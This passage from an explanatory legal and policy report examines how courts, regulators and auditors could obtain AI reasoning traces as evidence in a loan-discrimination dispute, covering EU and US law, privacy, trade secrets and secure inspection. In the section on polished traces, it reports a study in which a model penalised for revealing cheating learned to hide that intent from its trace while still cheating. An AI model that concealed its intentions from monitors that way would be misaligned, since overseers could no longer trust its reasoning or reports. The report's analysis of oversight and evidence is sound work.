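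The Commission sent information requests in August 2026, the month it gained its enforcement powers. Such a request may be more useful than an evaluation for investigating a past incident, because experts with access to a model can generate new traces, but only stored records show what an agent wrote at the time. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the powers will cover models released before August 2025 only from August 2027, and fines can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover.

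The Commission could examine whether a widely used model treats mothers differently, if that bore on systemic risk or on the developer's compliance. It has no mandate to investigate individual decisions, such as why a lender refused a particular applicant.

### What American law requires companies to show

In the United States, an older law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, helps the applicant more than any of the new AI statutes. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitles her to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender must also keep her application, and any other recorded information it used in evaluating her, for 25 months.

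Her lawyer could argue that this includes the reasoning trace, since the agent's later steps drew on it. The lender would reply that it never had a readable copy. But if it had received encrypted reasoning blocks and deleted them after a month, it would have to explain why they didn't count as recorded information. The argument is harder to make for the developer's logs, because the rule binds creditors, not their suppliers.

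Bank examiners can inspect a bank's records without suspecting a violation. For certain services a bank contracts out, federal regulators can also examine the supplier's work as if the bank had done it on its own premises. It is debatable whether a hosted language model is one of those services. If it is, examiners could ask the developer for records that the bank has never held. Examination results are generally confidential, so the applicant would benefit only if the examiners acted on what they found.

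The newer state laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law gives outside auditors no right of access, but these developers must publish their safety frameworks, disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, and send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

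One of its provisions is still hard to apply without evidence of reasoning. Developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer would probably have to read the model's traces to tell deception from error. But the report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short plain statement of what happened, so the state receives the developer's conclusion without the traces.

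New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same approach. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office would learn of an incident while most logs with a 30-day retention limit still existed, but the 72-hour deadline is useful only if somebody tells the developer to preserve those logs.

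Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed rules for AI auditing and certification. AB 1405 proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report misconduct. SB 813 proposed private organisations that would certify AI developers, with some protection from lawsuits for those that passed. Rules like these could make audits more trustworthy, but registering an auditor does not oblige a company to open its files. The auditor's access would still depend on the contract, unless the certifying body required access to traces or weights for certification.

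The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has broader powers to compel evidence. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer detailed written questions without suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, asking how they generate responses and test for harm to children. When it investigates possible violations, it can issue civil investigative demands for documents, written answers, physical items and testimony, and ask a federal court to enforce them.

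These powers do not exclude reasoning traces. The FTC would have to show that the traces were relevant and the burden reasonable, much as a claimant would in discovery, but it wouldn't need to file a lawsuit first. It could issue a demand before the developer's logs expired, which the applicant's lawyer usually cannot do. Its 2026 inquiry into AI companies could therefore obtain records that no private claimant has. The FTC also enforces credit discrimination law against many nonbank lenders, so it could investigate the lender and the developer together.

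### Access that developers grant by choice

So far, outsiders have read raw traces mainly because developers let them. Four developers gave METR access to traces for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. Although METR was not looking at loan decisions, a developer that has let an outside organisation read its traces under agreed conditions will find it harder to persuade a judge that no protective order could make disclosure safe. The developer can still argue that sharing traces with someone who is suing it is different.

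Developers have since pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for an extended period instead of visiting after an incident. An embedded evaluator could solve some of the problems that the METR and Redwood team had. She could ask for a transcript before the developer deleted it, run a model before the developer withdrew it, and learn how the logging worked before she needed to rely on it. How much she could establish would depend on the terms, especially whether she could choose her own questions and publish the answers without the company's approval. But she would be looking for dangerous behaviour by the developer's models, and would have little reason to examine how one lender's agent treats maternity gaps.

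The accord on outside auditing that AI companies signed at the White House in 2026 is voluntary too. A company that turned an auditor away would break its promise without violating a statute. But the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a developer advertised its independent audits to customers and then denied the auditors the access it had described, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

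An evaluator who has read the traces could also become a witness. A confidentiality agreement does not by itself protect her from a subpoena, and her notes might outlast the traces. A developer that expected to be sued would therefore have a reason to limit what she writes down.

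## Trade secrets, user privacy and the incentive to keep fewer records

Developers have reasons to withhold records besides fear of a subpoena. Someone who stole a copy of a model's weights could use it as easily as the owner can, and reasoning traces contain a lot of other people's personal information. Courts have long handled secret formulas and private letters, but the protections they developed suit some kinds of AI evidence much better than others.

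### What a developer could lose

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive. Anyone who copied the file and had suitable hardware could run the model, strip out its safety training and sell access to it, and the developer could never get the copy back. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rate threats to remote evaluations by how capable and determined the attacker is. The threats range from somebody accidentally posting an access key online to a government exploiting unknown software flaws to steal weights. A judge can punish the applicant's lawyer for leaking the weights, but the threat of punishment would not deter a foreign intelligence service from breaking into her firm.

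Traces are valuable to competitors, who can train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained an open-weight model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took less than half an hour, and the trained model outscored OpenAI's first reasoning model on competition mathematics. When OpenAI released its model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw traces.

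The researchers had chosen their questions for difficulty and variety, though. A rival would learn much less from a thousand traces about loan applications, and almost nothing from the trace behind one refusal. The developer therefore has a strong objection to a request for a large, varied sample, but a weak one to the applicant's request for her own trace.

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights easily qualify. For a single reasoning trace, the developer would have to explain the commercial value of keeping that text secret. American judges can order disclosure of even a valid trade secret on protective terms. Cen and colleagues complain that companies still use trade secret claims to slow or block access to training data and source code, and argue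 that courts should ask how much access is proportionate.

### What users could lose

The loan agent's trace would repeat much of the application and the credit file. It might also contain information the applicant never disclosed, such as an inference from her employment dates that she has a child. If the agent had first opened the file of a stranger with the same name, the trace could include details of his debts too. He has no part in the lawsuit and might never learn that lawyers were reading about him.

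Chatbot conversations are often intimate, and users write about their spouses, patients and colleagues as well as themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege" to protect these conversations. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI has used people's queries and the model's answers as training data. Users' claim to privacy is no weaker because of this, but OpenAI is a less convincing advocate for it.

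American users may also have a protection that leaves judges less discretion. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that transmit or store communications for the public from disclosing the contents, with exceptions that include warrants but not subpoenas in civil lawsuits. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that chatbot providers probably count as both kinds of company, because they transmit prompts and replies and then store them. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal court in California applied the Act to private messages on Facebook and MySpace. No reported decision has settled whether it also protects conversations with a chatbot.

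The comparison with private messages is imperfect because Facebook carries a message to another person, whereas a chatbot developer's own system answers the user's prompt. A court could therefore decide that the developer is the recipient, and the Act allows recipients to disclose what they receive. Raw traces are even less like ordinary messages, since the developer never sends them to anyone in readable form. The developer could reply that a trace repeats the user's prompt, so disclosing the trace would also disclose the prompt.

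A lawyer can avoid this dispute by going through the customer. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal court found that the city controlled text messages stored by its pager company and ordered it to authorise their release. In *Al Noaimi v. Zaid* (2012), another court ordered a man to consent to the release of his stored emails. A judge could likewise order the lender, as the developer's customer, to consent. The developer could still object that the trace is a trade secret, but it would have trouble relying on the lender's privacy.

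Suing the developer directly might not get around the Act. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), where YouTube was itself the defendant, a New York federal court held that the Act has no exception for civil discovery.

### The order to keep deleted conversations

OpenAI promises to remove deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered the company, as part of the copyright litigation, to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". According to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, the order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and those that privacy obligations required it to delete. OpenAI did not tell users about the order until 5 June.

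According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Wang wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement. The concern was reasonable, because someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely than other users to delete the conversation. But to keep that evidence, OpenAI also had to keep the deleted conversations of people who had never asked about a newspaper.

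OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) raises the question of whether the order violated European data protection law but does not answer it directly. The company said only that it had to follow the law and that the newspaper's demand did not align with its privacy standards. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased, except when the data is necessary for legal claims. OpenAI could have relied on that exception, but a regulator might doubt that an American copyright lawsuit made it necessary to keep every deleted chat in Europe.

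The parties avoided a ruling on this by making a deal. The deal let OpenAI resume deletion from 26 September 2025 and stop keeping older conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI still had to preserve other users' older conversations, and later outputs from accounts the parties had agreed on.

The order never applied to business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI stored none of their data. Willison predicted at the time that paying customers might move to providers whose retention policies the order did not override. A customer that wanted to avoid future preservation orders could also arrange for its provider to store nothing.

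### Ways to show evidence without giving it away

A judge who accepts both objections can still allow some access on terms that reduce the risk. The table compares the main options. A source-code room is a supervised room, or an isolated computer system, where the other side can inspect material without taking copies.

| Protection | What an examiner can do | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Protective order | Keep copies of the traces and analyse them with her own tools | Everything she holds, if someone on her side is careless, dishonest or hacked |
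| Source-code room | Read and search files on equipment that the developer supplies | Whatever she remembers or notes, and her line of inquiry if the developer can watch |
| On-site work | Run experiments on the weights using the developer's hardware | Know-how that she could take to a competitor |
| Remote research interface | Run experiments on a model that she can't download | Internal numbers from which she could reconstruct some weights |
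| Neutral expert | Carry out whatever inspection the court orders and report to both sides | Less than with two rival experts, but the report may still reveal secrets |
| Private review by the judge | Read a trace and choose which passages to release | Almost nothing beyond those passages |
| De-identification | Study patterns across many people's records | Identities that a reader can infer from the remaining details |
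| Secure hardware | Run agreed tests without seeing the weights | The test results, and clues from timing or power use |
| Cryptographic proof | Confirm one stated fact about a model's calculation | Only that fact, if the method is sound |

For a single trace, it would usually be enough for the judge to review the text privately and then issue a protective order. She could read it in minutes and redact the stranger's debts. But she should let the applicant's lawyer see the rest before deciding what it means, because an unexplained reference to employment dates could matter more to the lawyer than to her.

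Inspection on the developer's equipment can put the inspecting side's work at risk. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI gave the news organisations two virtual machines on which to search its training data. After they had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and search results disappeared from one machine. The news organisations said OpenAI's engineers had deleted the files, while OpenAI blamed improper use of the system. As Cen and colleagues recount, the news organisations then asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements. The two sides ended up with a method in which OpenAI would search for the newspapers' web addresses and for matching six-word sequences, although this could miss articles that other sites had paraphrased. An order giving a loan applicant's expert access should at least let the expert keep encrypted backups that the developer can neither read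 nor delete.

Casper and colleagues warn of a different risk with a remote interface, that an auditor might reconstruct a model's weights without downloading them. Suppose one step in the model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. With only one input, if 2 goes in and 6 comes out, the weight must be 3. With 10,000 inputs, the auditor could calculate every weight in the step from 10,000 independent sets of numbers taken before and after it. An expert who saved all the activations from a few hundred loan applications, each hundreds of tokens long, would have more than enough sets. But to train a probe she needs activations from only one point in the model, so the judge could limit her to those.

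On-site work avoids sending such numbers outside the company. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visiting nuclear facilities. They also suggest that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly recruit those employees. Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site evaluations, but consider them unfeasible for now because governments would fear foreign espionage. That concern hardly applies when an American court sends an American expert to an office in San Francisco. OpenAI has also already let outsiders work on its premises, after the Hugging Face attack.

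Secure hardware reduces how much each side has to trust the other. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its working memory, so even the computer's owner can't see what is happening inside. It also issues a signed statement of what software it has loaded. The expert could therefore run paired applications on the developer's model without seeing the weights, and the developer could not see her tests or secretly switch models. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called this the most promising way to protect a model during evaluation, but did not know whether it could handle models with billions of weights. Model size is becoming less of an obstacle because Nvidia now builds a version of this protection into its main AI chips.

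Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal even less. The developer would first publish a fingerprint of the weights, then prove mathematically that the model with that fingerprint produces a particular output from a particular input. The expert could check the proof without seeing the weights. If the developer had published the fingerprint before the refusal, the proof could confirm that her tests used the same version of the model. She still wouldn't know why the model reacted to the gap. Tlaie and Farrell also doubt that existing methods work for the largest models, and they consider homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on encrypted data, far from ready for modern language models.

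### Removing names and adding noise

De-identification was one of the protections that persuaded Judge Stein to uphold the order for 20 million ChatGPT logs. Lee doubts that de-identification can always work, because it depends largely on what a user reveals in a conversation. For example, an applicant who is the only vet in her village is easy to identify even without her name.

Removing too much can make the records useless as evidence. In July 2026 the news organisations said that OpenAI had made about 19 billion automated redactions to the sample, leaving it almost unusable. If that figure is right, it averages about 950 redactions per conversation. In the loan case, a program that removed everything related to family or health would remove the maternity gap, the fact in dispute.

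Another option, differential privacy, adds random noise to published totals so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Suppose an expert asks how many of 1,000 applicants with maternity gaps the lender refused, and the true answer is 300. The software might add or subtract a random number, typically about 10, and report 309. That is accurate enough to support a claim about how the lender treats the group. But it can't show whether the lender refused one named applicant, because noise of about 10 hides an answer that can only be 0 or 1.

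### Who decides what is secret

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a woman known as CK was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company replied that it didn't have to add to what it had already told her, because doing so would reveal a trade secret.

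The company's information was hard to reconcile with the refusal, because the score it gave her suggested very good credit. The Vienna court handling the case appointed an expert to work out what she would need. The expert listed the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the company had answered truthfully.

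That list would include other people's data as well as the company's formula. The Court of Justice held that a company that objects to disclosing such information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The result may not be a refusal to provide any information. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a country cannot decide the outcome of every case in advance.

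In Europe, the company has to show its evidence to an independent decision-maker before it can rely on secrecy. This is considerably better than the position in the United States, where a claimant must justify her request using facts that only the company knows. The Vienna court also showed that a neutral expert can turn a vague right to an explanation into a specific list of records.

A loan applicant would still have difficulty using the ruling against a lender that uses a hosted model. The duty falls on the company responsible for processing her data, which is the lender, and the lender cannot give a judge a raw trace that it can't read. The lender might also argue that an employee made the final choice, since the ruling covers only fully automated decisions. The procedure is also slow: CK had an enforceable decision in October 2019, but in February 2025 her case was still going back to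 a court in Vienna to determine what the company had to tell her.

### Whether companies would simply stop keeping traces

Every protection discussed so far depends on a record existing. If courts start using traces against companies, the companies may delete them sooner, have their models write out less reasoning, or train them to make it look innocent. Claimants would then gain little, and developers would lose a way of detecting dangerous behaviour. This argument is serious, but it is much stronger for some systems than for others.

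Deleting records early is the easiest response. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa applicant challenged a refusal by immigration officers who used a tool called Chinook to display applications in spreadsheets. The government deleted the spreadsheets every day, so none were left to inspect by the time of the lawsuit.

American sanctions mainly address deletion that happens after a company should have expected a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) applies when a party had a duty to preserve data, lost it because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and cannot replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order only what is needed to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. Harsher penalties, up to losing the case, require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. The rule doesn't apply to a developer that is not a party, or to a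 company that deletes its traces every night before any dispute arises.

Companies face greater risks once a judge or investigator is involved. A judge can punish a company for violating a court order without finding that it meant to hide evidence. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

The OpenAI litigation may show how far a judge will go in sanctioning a company over missing logs. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations asked for sanctions on 9 July 2026, alleging that OpenAI had deleted logs and concealed its search tools for two years. They said a privacy engineer's testimony had revealed that OpenAI already had two searchable samples, of about 10 million and 78 million conversations, before the lawsuit began, and that it had deleted or compressed billions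 of records despite the preservation order. They want the court to bar OpenAI from using some of its own data as evidence, and to find that the missing logs could have contained many copies of their articles. OpenAI calls the accusations false. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that it told the judge in August that it had neither violated the order nor misrepresented its ability to search.

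A company that never stored traces would avoid this kind of dispute and could save money. Suppose, for illustration, that a lender expects 100 disputes a year, and that a trace would cost it an extra $50,000 in each of 20 disputes and save it $20,000 in each of 30 others. Keeping traces would then cost the lender $1 million and save it $600,000, for a net cost of $400,000 a year. If the law applied a presumption against any lender without a trace, and this added $10,000 to the cost of each dispute, deleting traces would cost the lender $1 million a year, which is more than the net cost of keeping them.

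Existing law rarely creates that presumption. The EU's new Product Liability Directive presumes a defect when a manufacturer fails to disclose required evidence, but it requires manufacturers to disclose only evidence at their disposal. A duty to keep traces for a fixed period would address early deletion more directly, but it would also expose users to the privacy risks that deletion is meant to prevent. A lender could limit those risks by keeping only the traces from refused loan applications, encrypting them, and deleting them once the deadline for a legal challenge had passed.

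Developers also have reasons to keep traces. They use them to find faults and detect attacks, and a developer accused of building an unsafe agent might need them in its defence. A lender that only wants a decision on each application has much less use for traces, so its threat to delete them is more believable than a developer's.

### Shorter and more polished traces

A lender could also choose a setting that makes the model reason less, or a model that doesn't write out its reasoning at all. This might not make its loan decisions noticeably worse, since simple judgments often don't depend on written reasoning. An agent planning a long computer attack or repairing a large program would probably perform worse if it wrote less, and its traces are also more informative. Companies can therefore shorten traces with the least loss of performance for decisions like loans, where the traces were least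 reliable to begin with.

Polishing a trace is a greater danger because it leaves a record that could mislead a court. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The model learned to leave the intention out of its trace but kept cheating at a significant rate. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on models to produce acceptable-looking traces, and Korbak and colleagues have raised similar concerns. OpenAI says it hides traces from the graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, so that the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good.

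This practice serves OpenAI's interests as well as the public's, because a developer that trained its model to write presentable traces could no longer rely on them to monitor the model. But the practice may not fully remove the pressure on traces to look good. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so a model rewarded for careful-sounding answers may start to write careful-sounding traces too. Outsiders also have to take OpenAI's word that it follows the practice. A lawyer who wants to rely on a trace or challenge one should ask the developer's engineers under oath whether any grader saw the reasoning during training.

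The lender can make its model's reasoning traces look better without training the model. It might be enough to instruct the model to rely on practical factors, which hid irrelevant influences in Duzan and Cooper Stickland's experiments. The traces would look the same whether the lender gave the instruction in good faith or to protect itself. However, the instruction would appear in the transcript, so the applicant's lawyer should obtain the instructions along with the trace.

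### Cockpit recordings and the limits of the comparison

Aviation law offers a possible compromise by giving investigators the recordings while mostly keeping them out of lawsuits. People suing after an American crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's report, and a judge must privately review any unpublished part of a cockpit recording before they can obtain it. The Federal Aviation Administration also promises not to use cockpit voice recordings to fine pilots or suspend their licences. These protections are meant to help pilots speak more freely and accept being recorded, by assuring them that others will use their words mainly to prevent accidents.

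Copying these rules for AI might encourage developers to open their traces to investigators, but the comparison with aviation fails in several ways.

Airlines must carry recorders, whether or not the law limits how the recordings are used. Even required recordings can be lost if the retention period is too short. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the cockpit recorder kept only the most recent two hours of audio, and it recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time. Congress responded that year by requiring 25-hour recorders. AI developers mostly have no comparable duty to record reasoning, and limiting the use of traces in court would not create one.

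The protection for pilots also rests on the concern that a pilot who fears losing her job may say less in the cockpit. A court's decision, however, changes a model's traces only if a company responds by changing the model's training or instructions. Lawmakers could address that directly by forbidding developers to reward acceptable-looking traces and requiring them to keep records of what their graders saw.

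Crash victims also need the recording less than a loan applicant needs the trace. A public agency investigates the crash and publishes factual reports that victims may use. On international flights, a treaty makes the airline liable for proven damages up to about $200,000 per passenger without proof of fault. No agency investigates an ordinary loan refusal, and the applicant usually has to prove discrimination herself. If lawmakers copied only aviation's limits on evidence, she would lose her right to use the trace and still have nobody to investigate for her.
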